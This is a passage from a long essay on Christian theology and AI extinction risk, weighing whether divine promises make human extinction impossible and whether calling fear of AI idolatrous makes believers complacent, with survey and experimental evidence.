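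His reading fits the words better than Piper's, because God speaks in Genesis 8:21 about what he himself will do and in Genesis 9:11 about water. The words about the seasons reasonably apply to nuclear war, since smoke from burning cities could block the sun and ruin harvests for years. They apply less clearly to AI, since a machine that killed everyone with a pathogen would leave summer and winter as they were. Someone could reply that a harvest needs farmers, but that is a weak reason to ignore a danger.

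In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) suggests that the Bible makes self-inflicted extinction look like a real possibility. He cites Revelation 20, where the nations gather for war shortly before the earth and the heavens vanish. This is a poor example of self-inflicted extinction, because fire from heaven destroys the armies in verse 9. His argument from experience is better. Believers already accept that God's providence is compatible with all the misery in history, so they can hardly be sure that God would prevent extinction.

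George Pitcher, in a Premier Christianity column about the 2023 extinction statement, wrote that the comforting thought that God must win any contest with a mad scientist "begins to sound complacent". He argued that people might suffer terribly before God won, and that Christians may worship a God who would let humanity, "in its free will, destroy itself" and would then start again from nothing. A homily in the Catholic magazine America (2022) similarly says that God might let ages pass after a man-made Armageddon and then create a new human species.

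If God did that, there would be living people for Christ to judge even though the present human race had died out. Most Christians would find this a strained reading of the creed. A church with no living members for thousands of years seems like one that Hades has beaten, although Catholics could answer that the saints in heaven belong to the church too. Paul's words are a weaker objection than they seem. He was comforting Thessalonians whose friends had died, and he seems to have expected to be alive when Christ came, so he was not predicting whether humanity would survive.

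The promise to Noah is thus weak evidence that people cannot destroy themselves, but the creed gives anyone who accepts it a fairly strong reason to believe that humanity will last until Christ returns.

### The priest's essay

The priest who wrote the forum essay once worked in electronic engineering and was studying for a doctorate in theology at Durham University. He thinks Christians should give up the assumption that humanity is bound to survive. His argument has four main steps:

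1. Until the atomic bomb, people had no means of wiping themselves out, so theologians had no reason to ask whether God would let them. Aquinas treated a universe without humans as an impossible supposition.
2. God has not fixed the date of the end. Many early Christian writers thought that prayer and repentance could bring it closer or put it off, and Tertullian prayed for its delay.
3. A person can fail to become what God wants them to be, and humanity as a whole may be able to fail in the same way.
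4. So humanity could destroy itself against God's will, and Christians have no right to presume that Christ would return just in time.

He writes that presuming this treats the end of the world as "history's safety net". He also explains why a Christian should want a long future. God promised Abraham as many descendants as there are stars, and Jesus sent his followers to all nations without setting a time limit. St Peter could not have foreseen the basilica that now stands where he died, and Christians thousands of years from now may discover forms of prayer and music that nobody today can imagine.

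The second step supports the fourth less than the priest needs, because Tertullian asked God to delay the end but still expected it to come. In the comments, the priest defended the third step. He wrote that theologians have learned to live with the tension between God's care and a person's freedom to fail, and he was optimistic that they could do the same for the species. The commenter replied that the cases differ because the Bible says some individuals will be lost, so theologians had to reconcile that with a loving God. They have no such reason to explain how humanity could die out before Christ returns, because the Bible seems to teach that it won't.

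The priest's comparison with individuals does not answer this objection about what the Bible teaches. But he could reach his practical conclusion without answering it, because people can have a duty to prevent something even if they are certain it will not happen.

### Promises that God keeps through people

A second commenter on the essay gave the example of being certain, while writing the comment, of finishing and posting it. That certainty was no reason to stop typing. The first commenter objected that Christians believe in a God who intervenes in the world, not in a world that runs by itself towards a predictable result. That is true, but a God who intervenes can still choose to act through what people do.

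In Acts 27, Paul is a prisoner on a ship in a storm, and an angel tells him that nobody on board will die. He passes the promise on. When the sailors later try to escape in the ship's boat, he warns the centurion that unless they stay, the others cannot be saved, and the soldiers cut the boat loose. Paul had a direct promise of survival, and he still thought everyone could drown if the crew left.

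Expecting God to find somebody else doesn't excuse a believer from acting. In Esther 4:14, Mordecai tells Queen Esther that if she keeps silent, help for the Jews will come from another place, but she and her father's family will perish. He is confident that his people will survive, and he still thinks she should risk her life for them.

Other writers compare the danger of extinction with everyday problems. David Wohlever Sánchez, in *Christianity & Existential Risk*, notes that if God's control of the world made reducing the risk of extinction pointless, it would make fighting poverty pointless too. Riedener points out that Christians who believe every road accident accords with God's will still stop at red lights and check their brakes. In a footnote, he considers whether trust in God might justify slightly less caution, but doubts that it would justify Christians in checking their brakes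 half as often as atheists.

These comparisons work better against a general appeal to God being in charge than against an appeal to a specific promise. God has not promised to abolish poverty or car crashes, but the first commenter argues that he has ruled out extinction. Paul's ship is a closer comparison because it involved a promise. Piper also believes that God has ruled out universal devastation, yet he still tells Christians to do their part to prevent nuclear war, because mass killing attacks people who bear God's image.

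### Disasters that leave survivors

Even the argument from the creed guarantees very little. Nearly everyone alive today could die before Christ returned, and he would still find both the living and a church as long as a few thousand people were alive, some of them Christians.

Many catastrophes have killed a large share of humanity without ending it. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, by most estimates. Tyler Wigg-Stevenson says in *Will History End in Nuclear War?* (2022) that Genghis Khan killed forty million people, about a tenth of everyone then alive. That figure is at the high end of estimates, but God's promises did not prevent the massacres. The essayist for Imagining the Digital Future is confident that AI cannot wipe out humanity, but thinks people who use it for greed and cruelty could bring on a new dark age, after which the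 survivors would have to reinvent basic technology.

The texts are also compatible with an existential disaster without extinction, such as a superintelligence keeping a small human population alive under its control forever. Christians might hope that God would free these people, but the texts about survival do not indicate when.

### Relying on rescue

In Matthew 4, the devil takes Jesus to the highest point of the Temple and tells him to throw himself off, quoting a promise in Psalm 91 that angels will catch him. Jesus does not dispute the promise but answers with a command from Deuteronomy, "Do not put the Lord your God to the test." A person can therefore believe that God would rescue him and still do wrong by making the rescue necessary. Christian moral theologians call this sort of reliance presumption.

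Wigg-Stevenson, who wants to abolish nuclear weapons, applies the command to people who trust God to prevent a final nuclear war. He says they turn "testing God into a survival strategy". He objects equally to those who welcome such a war as part of God's plan and to those who conclude that God will not help and people are on their own. He believes that God will not let nuclear war end humanity, that people must do everything they can to prevent it, and that if it happened, it would be both God's judgement and their fault. He admits that he has not found a satisfactory theory to reconcile these beliefs. They are easier to reconcile if his claim that such a war could happen is about what people are able to do, not what God intends.

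Matthew 4 applies most directly to people who create the danger. An engineer who releases a system that he thinks might kill everyone, trusting God to stop it, is testing God in much the same way Jesus would have by jumping off the Temple. A retired teacher who doesn't worry because she believes God will preserve humanity is not testing God. She might come closer to doing so if she voted against safety laws for that reason.

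Jews have argued about reliance on miracles since antiquity. In the Talmud (Pesachim 64b), Abaye and Rava disagree about how the Temple gates closed once the courtyard was full of people bringing their Passover lambs. Abaye held that the gates closed by themselves, and that people could rely on this miracle. Rava held that people closed them, because nobody should rely on a miracle. Later authorities generally followed Rava, and his principle became a familiar rule of Jewish law. Rabbi Yannai says more bluntly in Shabbat 32a that nobody should stand in a dangerous place expecting a miracle, in case it does not come.

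People can follow the rule and still be very confident about the future. Someone who heard the rabbi Shlomo Wolbe speak in about 1981 recalls him assuring his audience that nuclear extinction was impossible, since it would mean that evil had won and the messianic prophecies had failed. A rabbi could believe that and still insist that people close the gates. Muslims make a similar point with a saying attributed to Muhammad, in which a man asks whether to tie his camel or trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God.

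### Riedener's argument from Aquinas

These replies show only that belief in God's care does not excuse neglect. Riedener goes further and argues that Christians have a serious duty to reduce the risk of extinction. He starts from Aquinas because Aquinas worked out his moral theory so fully, but he thinks other Christians should be able to accept most of the argument. He considers cases in which humans cause their own extinction and no other intelligence replaces them.

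Aquinas thought that people can learn what God intends for them from their natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If humanity drove itself extinct, it would permanently fail in this duty and lose the chance to do anything else that God made it for.

Humanity's self-destruction would probably also involve pride, which Aquinas considered the worst sin. Decisions about life and death belong to God. People who perished because of a weapon or machine they could not control would have overestimated their own mastery and decided the fate of everyone who might have lived after them. Riedener therefore finds pride in people who take such risks. This is nearly the reverse of the charge that fearing AI is idolatry, because the person who worries about the machine is the one showing humility about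 human power.

Last, he considers the value of what would be lost. Aquinas held that humans are the only creatures with bodies who can know God and who bear his image. A world of lizards might still be beautiful, but without people it would lack the most valuable thing God put in it.

Aquinas thought intentions matter. For example, he allowed a person to kill an attacker in self-defence if the defender meant only to save his own life. But he also held that someone who kills by accident, through failing to take due care, is in a sense guilty of homicide. People building AI could be guilty in this sense if their carelessness led to everyone's death, even if none of them intended it. Riedener compares a driver who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. The driver does not want to hurt anyone, but he is risking lives for a small benefit when he could slow down.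 Similarly, AI may bring great benefits, but its developers could take many precautions without losing much of that benefit.

Riedener concludes that reducing the risk of extinction is a "perfect duty", like the duty not to kill. Humanity cannot make up for risking extinction by doing good elsewhere, just as a man cannot make up for reckless driving by giving to the poor. It also makes no moral difference that the victims may die far in the future. But Aquinas holds that some acts are always wrong, so Christians may not murder or lie to prevent extinction, even if the number of lives at stake seems to justify it.

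This is the most careful religious argument for reducing the risk, but it has two gaps. The first is that a duty not to endanger others falls most heavily on the people endangering them. A nurse who has nothing to do with AI already fulfills that duty, and it is unclear why she should give money to AI safety research instead of disaster relief. Riedener says he is mostly discussing what humanity owes collectively, but he also says that Christians have strong reasons to make such donations. To connect the two claims, he would need to explain how a collective duty divides among people with very different amounts of influence.

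The other gap concerns AI. He sets aside cases in which something replaces humanity, as a superintelligence would if it killed everyone and continued to exist. Most of the argument still applies to these cases, because humanity would still have died out and would still have been proud. Whether the universe would have lost its only embodied bearer of God's image depends on whether a machine could bear that image, a question he raises but does not answer.

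### Kaufman's case against an all-controlling God

Gordon Kaufman, a theologian at Harvard, doubted that people could combine effort with trust in a God who controls everything. In *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985), he argued roughly as follows:

1. People are now able to end human life on earth.
2. Those who believe that God controls history take comfort in the thought that he will not allow this.
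3. The comfort keeps them from facing the danger and taking full responsibility for it.
4. So they should give up the belief that God controls history.

Kaufman did not want to give up the word "God". According to *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On* (James, 2025), he first used it mainly as a reminder that human abilities are limited and human values questionable. By the 1990s he was using it for the creativity at work throughout the universe, which would go on without people. He also refused to consider life after death, because he thought hope for it would make people feel less urgency about this life.

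James, a Presbyterian pastor who has written a book about Kaufman, asks whether Kaufman wrongly assumed that the more power God has, the less responsibility humans have. James prefers the theologian Kathryn Tanner's view that God's action makes people more able to act. He adds that calm is better than constant alarm in a crisis, and that trusting in the final triumph of good is better than fighting off destruction while expecting to lose. That seems right for a pilot whose engine has failed, but less clearly right for a voter or a government minister, who may never act without some alarm.

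Kaufman also later weakened his own case for urgency. He came to believe that humanity would eventually die out whatever it did, which, as James observes, makes the nuclear threat look less exceptional than it did in 1985. Wigg-Stevenson objects more fundamentally that Kaufman abandons the hope Christians have always had for history.

Bauckham taught at Manchester, where Kaufman first gave the book as lectures. In *Theology after Hiroshima* (1985), he acknowledges a debt to those lectures and to his conversations with Kaufman about providence. In the article on the Flood, Bauckham agrees that people may not count on God to prevent a nuclear war, but he keeps the belief that God is committed to human survival. Kaufman thought this belief would make Christians passive. Bauckham thinks it should encourage them to act, because it assures people who work for peace that God is on their side.

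Surveys could show which effect is more common. Even if Kaufman was right about that, most believers would say that a belief can have bad effects and still be true. Kaufman's answer was that ideas about God are human constructions, which people should rebuild when they no longer give good guidance. Someone who thinks God really made a promise cannot accept that answer, but she can accept his warning and be more careful about what she infers from the promise.

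### A disaster that could kill a third of humanity

Suppose such a believer is certain that humanity will still exist when Christ returns. Experts she trusts tell her there is a 3 percent chance over the next ten years that AI will help a small group make a pathogen able to kill a third of the world's population. (The figures are invented.) Nothing in her faith rules this out. In Revelation 9:18, plagues kill a third of humanity, and history continues afterward.

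If a catastrophe has a 3 percent chance of killing a third of the world's 8 billion people, or about 2.7 billion, the expected loss is 80 million lives. Laboratories could check who orders synthetic DNA, and AI companies could test their models before release. If these measures together lowered the chance to 2 percent, they would save about 27 million lives on average. A believer who accepts these figures has as much reason to support the measures as an atheist who accepts them.

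The experts also see a separate 1 percent chance of a worse pathogen that would kill everyone. Her neighbour counts this as another 80 million expected deaths, plus the loss of everyone who would have been born later. She believes God will not let everyone die, but this assures her only that somebody will survive. In Genesis, God brought humanity through the Flood with only eight people. If he stepped in that late again, nearly everyone would still die, so she could leave out the loss of later generations but almost none of the 80 million expected deaths. To expect God to step in earlier, she would need a promise that he will, and none of the texts contains one.

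In practice, she and her neighbour would disagree about very little. He might want to pay for a sealed refuge where a few hundred people could survive and start again, while she might think it unnecessary because God has guaranteed survivors. But if she remembered Paul's ship, she might wonder whether the refuge was how God meant to save the survivors.

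## The objection that the charge breeds complacency

A believer who carefully weighs the danger of AI will support safety measures. The complacency objection is about believers who stop thinking before they get that far. Someone who hears in church that fearing AI gives a machine the honour due to God may decide that the fear was the whole problem and never ask how likely a catastrophe is.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, Russell Moore, a Baptist theologian who writes for Christianity Today, said he was afraid the church was not ready for it. Eight days after Coxon's resignation, in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Moore (2026) noted that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control, and asked, "Why does no one care?"

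Moore shares much of the theology behind the idolatry charge. In a newsletter that May, *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*, Moore (2026) wrote that the builders of the Tower of Babel wanted to make a name for themselves and feared being scattered over the earth. He concluded that the story is "not so much about arrogance as about panic". He sees both motives in technology leaders, some of whom hope to upload their brains while others build bunkers.

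This is close to the symmetry claim, but Moore applies it to the people who build AI and doesn't tell everyone else to stop worrying. He writes that Silicon Valley "points out things of which we should rightly be afraid", but he objects to its remedy of giving limitless power to the clever people who promise to innovate a way out. The harms he lists there are inequality, unemployment and psychological decline, not extinction. He also expects an AI arms race to go far beyond nuclear proliferation, however, because nuclear weapons cannot design other nuclear weapons.

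The complacency objection contains a claim about evidence and a claim about behaviour. The claim about evidence runs like this:

1. How dangerous AI is depends on what the machines can do and how well people control them.
2. The idolatry charge is about what people worship, trust or fear.
3. So the charge gives no reason to think the danger is small.

The claim about behaviour needs different premises:

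1. Believers who hear that fear of AI is idolatrous will try to be less afraid.
2. People who are less afraid of a danger do less to prevent it.
3. So the charge makes believers do less about AI.

A reader can judge the claim about evidence by thinking it through, but judging the claim about behaviour requires finding out what believers do.

### Judging a warning by who gives it

The title of Moore's September column says that AI executives may be awful people and that their warnings may still be true. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, in The American Conservative, argues much the same without relying on religion. It accepts that there are good reasons to question a company that is about to sell shares, but calls it "sheer recklessness" to dismiss the warnings out of hand.

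Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, confronted Shyam Sankar of Palantir at the National Conservatism Conference in 2025. Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026) quotes him describing the AI industry as "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists". He said they want mass unemployment and see humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

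Sankar thinks AGI is a substitute faith for secular people, so he and Miller were each using other people's lack of religion as a reason to distrust them. Miller's complaint has more to do with the danger than Sankar's does, because developers who would welcome being replaced by machines have little reason to take precautions. But Miller would have to show that many developers think this way. And a devout engineer who trained the same system by the same methods would run much the same risk as an atheist.

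David Watts, the biophysicist who thinks machines would need robots to replace us, also told Evangelicals Now that the belief that superintelligence is inevitable is "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". Materialists hold that only matter exists, so a mind is something a brain does, and perhaps something a computer could do. A Christian who rejects materialism may doubt that a machine could ever understand anything. But a chess program wins whether or not it understands chess, and an AI would not need a soul to design a pathogen. Watts also denies only that superintelligence is inevitable, and Yudkowsky would agree with him on that, since he is trying to persuade people not to build it.

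The claim about evidence seems correct, but it counts against fewer writers than the objection suggests. The Blaze Media columnist who wrote about "The Evil God Delusion" argues from theology that doomers are deluded. But Safahi refuses to call the risk overblown, and Wells asks for guardrails. If either does harm, it is through how his words affect readers.

### End-times belief and climate policy

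The best-known evidence that religious belief makes people care less about a global danger concerns climate change. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) tried to explain why Americans supported government action on global warming less than existing theories predicted. They suspected that people who expect the world to end have less reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that arrive much later.

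They used a national survey from 2006 or 2007 (accounts differ) to compare people who believed in the Second Coming with otherwise similar people who did not. Belief lowered the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act by about 12 percent. When they left out party, ideology and distrust of the media, the figure rose "by almost 20 percent", according to Nature World News (2013). Some of the raw difference between believers and others is therefore probably political.

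If the 12 percent means percentage points, and half of the nonbelievers strongly agreed, then about 38 percent of comparable believers would have strongly agreed. That difference could matter in an election, but many believers would still want action. Barker and Bearce claimed only that believers were less likely to support action. In Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, a Christian critic took their paper to mean that believers "probably don't care" about environmental devastation, and rightly called that idea absurd.

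Barker and Bearce's measure of belief is a bigger problem. Nearly all churches teach that Christ will return, and someone can believe this without expecting him soon. Dolan (2013) quotes Barker and Bearce as saying that 76 percent of the Republicans in their sample believed in Christ's return. The question therefore measures conservatism as well as how far ahead people look. Controlling for party and ideology reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a few survey questions measure a person's politics only roughly.

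Fieldwork gives some support to their explanation. In *Lifeboat Theology*, Bjork-James (2020) draws on long research among evangelicals in Colorado Springs to argue that the dominant view among American evangelicals makes the earth's future redundant, because they look forward to a rapture that will signal the earth's end. She also describes a newer theology that is starting to compete with it.

Even if Barker and Bearce are right about climate, their explanation applies less well to AI. In a 2010 Pew poll that Torres (2017) cites, 41 percent of Americans, and 58 percent of white evangelicals, said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Someone who expects him around then may not worry much about the sea level in 2100. But Hubinger was talking about the next decade, so most of the people in that poll could not dismiss his forecast on the ground that the world would end first,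 unless they expected Christ very soon.

A focus group in an American church comes closer to the idolatry charge. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* reports that a man called Craig said it was important to distinguish protecting creation from worshipping it. A woman called Julie agreed. She said she did not want the polar bears to die, but this was "just a part of the world coming to an end like it's supposed to", and people could do nothing about it.

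Craig's warning against false worship came up here alongside Julie's reason for doing nothing, as the complacency objection would predict. But Julie gave up on the bears because she thought the end was coming, and she might have said the same if Craig had kept quiet. Craig was also worried about people worshipping what they wanted to protect, not what threatened it. The equivalent warning about AI would be that people who fear extinction are making an idol of humanity.

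### Who people think will end the world

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, asked 1,409 American adults about several kinds of danger, after six pilot studies with 2,079 people. The participants included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They first answered questions about how they thought the world would end. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to read about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological dangers. The technological dangers included unregulated AI.

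Participants rated how severe the danger was and how much of it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a massive share of the national budget. About a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. The results below come from Petrova (2026), *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, except the last row, which is a comment Billet made to the German broadcaster DW.

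| Belief about the end of the world | How people who held it tended to respond to global dangers |
|---|---|
| It is near | Saw them as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Human beings will cause it | Saw them as more severe |
| God or another supernatural power will cause it | Gave less support to extreme action |
| It will be a good thing | Tolerated more risk, but also gave more support to extreme action |
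| The believer has a part to play in it | Could tolerate threats that distress others, if they also expected a utopia afterwards |

The third row is the best evidence for the complacency objection. People who thought God would bring about the end of the world were less willing to support drastic measures, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism, neuroticism and a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

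The first row shows the opposite association, though, and often applies to the same people. Evangelicals and Muslims scored high on the belief that God will cause the end, and religious participants in general thought the end was closer than nonreligious ones did. If an evangelical holds both beliefs, the belief that God will cause the end goes with less support for extreme action and the belief that it is close goes with more, so the overall effect could be small.

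Support for extreme action is also a poor measure of complacency. A person can take AI very seriously and still reject martial law. Moore does not want Congress to outlaw AI, because he thinks that would leave the United States at the mercy of hostile countries, as giving up its nuclear weapons would. Each participant read about only one of the five kinds of danger, so roughly 280 would have read about technology, a small group from which to draw conclusions about AI. The survey also cannot show that the beliefs caused the responses.

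Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor, resembles the people in the third and fourth rows. He told Mint that what he sees coming bothers him "for the other people that aren't ready", so his concern is for their souls. He also said when people hear predictions of doom, they start to think the preacher must have been right. Someone who takes a warning of disaster as proof that prophecy is coming true has less reason to want the disaster averted. But Hutchinson did not call anyone's fear idolatrous in that interview. His calm comes from his expectation of the rapture, so his case is better evidence about end-times beliefs than about the idolatry charge.

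Beliefs about the end times also do not always make people passive. Skrimshire (2019), in *Activism for End Times*, points out that Christian expectation of a coming new age has sometimes inspired peaceful, egalitarian revolution. People who think God wants them to help bring in his kingdom may work harder than people who expect to watch it arrive. Both groups believe in the end times, so that belief alone does not show which group someone belongs to.

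### Experiments on thinking about God

Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of a belief from the effects of everything else about the people who hold it, but experiments could. Two groups of psychologists seemed to have found experimental evidence for the complacency objection.

In 2015, Stanford University researchers published a series of studies in which people who had been thinking about God made riskier choices, whether or not they were religious. The proposed reason was that thoughts of God lead people to expect his protection. If so, almost any sermon about AI might make a congregation less careful. But the British Psychological Society's article *Reminders of god don’t actually encourage us to take risks* (2020) reports that the first preregistered replication, in which researchers committed to a method of analysis beforehand, did not find the effect.

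The other group, Karataş and Cutright (2023), studied AI directly. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, they reported that people who had been thinking about God were more willing to take recommendations from an AI. They proposed that thoughts of God make people feel small and remind them that humans make mistakes, which makes human advice less appealing. They also found a pattern consistent with their experiments in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries who could use robo-advisers, which are programs that manage investments.

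A team that included the psychologist Don Moore then repeated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online. The effects were close to zero, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.03, according to FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. A correlation of 0.03 means that thinking about God accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers.

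Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, acknowledge that they did not repeat the other three experiments and cannot say why the original effects failed to appear. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggest that the effect depends on how well participants follow the instructions and what they already think of AI. They may be right, but an argument should not rest on an effect that disappeared when other people ran the experiment. The international data remain, but religious countries differ from secular ones in many other ways, including how their banks work.

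Even a solid result would have had limited relevance, because someone who lets a program choose her pension fund does not necessarily stop caring whether AI might kill her.

### What religious people think of AI

More recently, *God or the machine* (2026) described two studies that linked stronger religious commitment to more negative attitudes towards AI itself. One surveyed 411 religious Americans on whether they saw AI as a threat, and examined their moral views, their belief that God created people in his image, and their aversion to "playing God" as possible explanations. The results suggest that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may account for part of the link.

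One idea behind the idolatry charge, that engineers are usurping God's place, may make people more worried about AI. A Christian who believes it has an extra reason to distrust what those engineers build. But this idea belongs to the part of the charge that condemns hope in AI, while the complacency objection is mostly about the part that condemns fear. A preacher who used both parts might raise as much concern as he calmed.

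A finding in Zheng and Law's *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026) seems to conflict with this. In two preregistered studies with 695 Americans, they found that religious believers were open to AI as a source of moral guidance, although many people assume believers would resist it. Perhaps people who are used to asking a pastor or a holy book for advice are more willing to ask for it in general. Believers might also dislike AI as a force in society and still find a chatbot useful, as many people do with social media.

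*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports another experiment, which tested whether AI competes with religion. In it, 1,400 people read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, and reading about AI lowered their religious conviction more. The researchers also wondered whether people see AI, like God, as outside the laws of nature. The main result gives some support to the worry that AI may take God's place in people's minds, but it doesn't show how much people fear AI.

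None of these studies tests the idolatry charge itself. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning churchgoers to hear a short sermon that calls fear of AI idolatrous, one that calls hope in AI idolatrous, or one on an unrelated topic. Afterwards they would ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is and invite them to sign a petition for safety testing. If the sermon against fear cut the share who signed from 50 percent to 45, a study with about 1,600 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that the charge makes believers care less is a reasonable guess, with some indirect evidence on both sides.

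### Fear with nothing to do

People who make the idolatry charge can reply that fear does not reliably lead to action either. Julie was resigned, and a secular person who is sure that AI will kill everyone may be just as resigned.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained that it failed to answer the most essential question, what people should do about it. She thinks posts like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. This suggests another answer to Moore's question about why no one cares, which is that plenty of people do care but may see nothing useful to do. A Pew survey cited by Mother Jones found that more than half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021.

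*Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the University of British Columbia's announcement of Billet's study, includes the claim that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. That seems to conflict with the finding that people who think the end is near support more extreme action. Both could be true if dread motivates people while they think action might work and discourages them once they don't. Supporting martial law in a survey also takes less effort than campaigning for years.

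If fear of AI does paralyse people, that does not help the idolatry charge much. A doctor whose patient is too frightened to start cancer treatment explains the treatment and makes the first appointment, rather than telling her that cancer is nothing to fear. Similarly, a pastor whose congregation is paralysed by fear of AI could tell them whom to write to.

Another reply is that fear of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Environmentalists have had the same argument. *The Lure of the Apocalypse* (2021), an article in *Studies in Christian Ethics*, discusses the complaint by Michael Shellenberger and others that alarming language distracts from the technical and political problems of climate change.

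For AI, there is good evidence against this reply. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments in which about 10,800 people in all read news headlines about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants worried more about present harms than about extinction. A few headlines in an online survey are not the same as years of sermons and news coverage, and Congress's time is more limited than the public's capacity for worry. Still, critics who say that talk of extinction distracts ordinary people need better evidence than they have so far.

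### Campaigners who called the bomb an idol

Supporters of the charge can also point to people who both condemned a technology as an idol and campaigned against it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, used the word "nuclearism" for a dependence on nuclear weapons that he thought resembled religious faith. In his view, people looked to the weapons for safety, and even a kind of salvation, although the weapons were the thing most likely to destroy them. G. Clarke Chapman, who taught religion at Moravian College, developed the idea in *Facing the Nuclear Heresy* (1986), arguing that nuclearism was a rival to Christianity and that churches should reject it as heresy.

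Both men thought that people idolised nuclear weapons, but neither concluded that the weapons were harmless. Lifton was active in the doctors' movement against nuclear war. Their example shows that someone can talk about idols without becoming passive. Such talk may also help a campaign, since it gives believers a reason to oppose the weapons that does not depend on estimating the chance of a war.

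But Lifton and Chapman were criticising people who trusted the bomb. Lifton thought most people feared it too little. He described a "psychic numbing" in which people stop feeling anything about a horror so they can carry on. A preacher who tells his congregation that fear of AI is idolatrous can hardly claim Lifton's support, because Lifton would have worried that the sermon was adding to the numbness.

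Some opponents of AI resemble Lifton and Chapman in this respect. A writer for The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, warns that autonomous AI could become "a modern Tower of Babel" and calls for laws that keep humans in charge of military targeting, nuclear command and other decisions where mistakes are irreversible. Steve Bannon, in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), said of AI that "we are summoning the demon". In September he and Senator Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. In his bestseller *Against the Machine*, the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, an Orthodox Christian, treats technology as half-alive, with an anti-Christian purpose of its own. All three give AI some spiritual importance, and none concludes that Christians can be complacent about it.

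However, people who campaign or write books against AI are not a fair sample of those who hear that it is an idol. An ordinary churchgoer might hear this and decide that prayer is the only suitable response.

### Persuading churches

Collin Hansen of The Gospel Coalition recalls that he and his colleagues "couldn't get anybody interested" in talking about AI in 2023 and 2024. Most articles accusing people who fear AI of idolatry came later, so the charge cannot explain much of that indifference. More likely, church leaders saw AI as a subject for technicians or had other things to deal with.

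Some Christians have since tried to change this. *God, Humanity and AI*, an article on a Seventh-day Adventist Church website, says that superhuman autonomous systems would be uncontrollable by nature, and mentions biological attacks, cyberattacks and automated warfare. Adventists, whose name refers to Christ's return, expect it soon. The article is slight evidence that people with a strong belief in the end times can still take the danger seriously.

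Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, a Catholic couple who have worked on Republican campaigns, are trying to win over conservatives. He runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, and she leads its Faith Coalition. In an interview with Shapira, in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, she said that she had not been following the subject two years earlier, but once she read that people might lose control of a superintelligence, she wanted to tell everyone about it. Her husband said that their main difficulty was finding the capacity to use everyone who wanted to help. Campaigners have a reason to claim strong support, but his remark is still some evidence that religious conservatives respond when someone gives them a task.

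Mother Jones reports, however, that the Christian investors Peter Thiel, Katherine Boyle of Andreessen Horowitz and Trae Stephens of the defence company Anduril present technological progress as a moral good that Christians have a duty to embrace. Will Manidis, an AI entrepreneur and a Christian, thinks the industry needs such arguments because it has failed to offer "a coherent apologetic", meaning a reasoned defence of a faith. He despairs of remarks like Altman's in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

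This message seems more likely than the idolatry charge to make Christians complacent, because it gives them a religious reason to want AI sooner. The charge might even protect them against the message, since a congregation that has just heard about the golden calf will probably be suspicious of an investor who says God wants them to welcome his product.

Campaigners on the other side could also overreach by calling AI the Antichrist. Evangelicals have heard preachers identify the Antichrist many times, and plenty have learned to distrust such claims. Hearing another one might make them doubt the rest of the warning, including the parts about pathogens and hacking.

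Randan Steinhauser's argument avoids this problem. She says that people are made in the image of God, and asks whether those who know about the danger and want to honour him have "a moral obligation to stand up and fight for humanity". She appeals to duty, so her argument would work just as well on someone who was not afraid. It also gives reason to doubt that people who are less afraid do less. Lifeboat crews, for example, train every week, even when the sea is calm and nobody is frightened. A preacher could tell people not to be terrified of AI and, in the same sermon, ask them to support safety laws. The complacency objection is strongest against preachers who don't ask for that support.

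## Telling reasonable fear from despair and presumption

A preacher who wants to calm people and also ask for their help has to know which fears to discourage. Aquinas addressed this problem around 1271, in the part of the *Summa Theologiae* on virtues and vices, and he named most of the faults that the two sides in the AI dispute accuse each other of. Critics of doomers accuse them of despair or cowardice. People who raise the complacency objection accuse those critics of presumption, or of a fearlessness that Aquinas considered a vice. He treated all four separately from idolatry.

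### Good and bad fears

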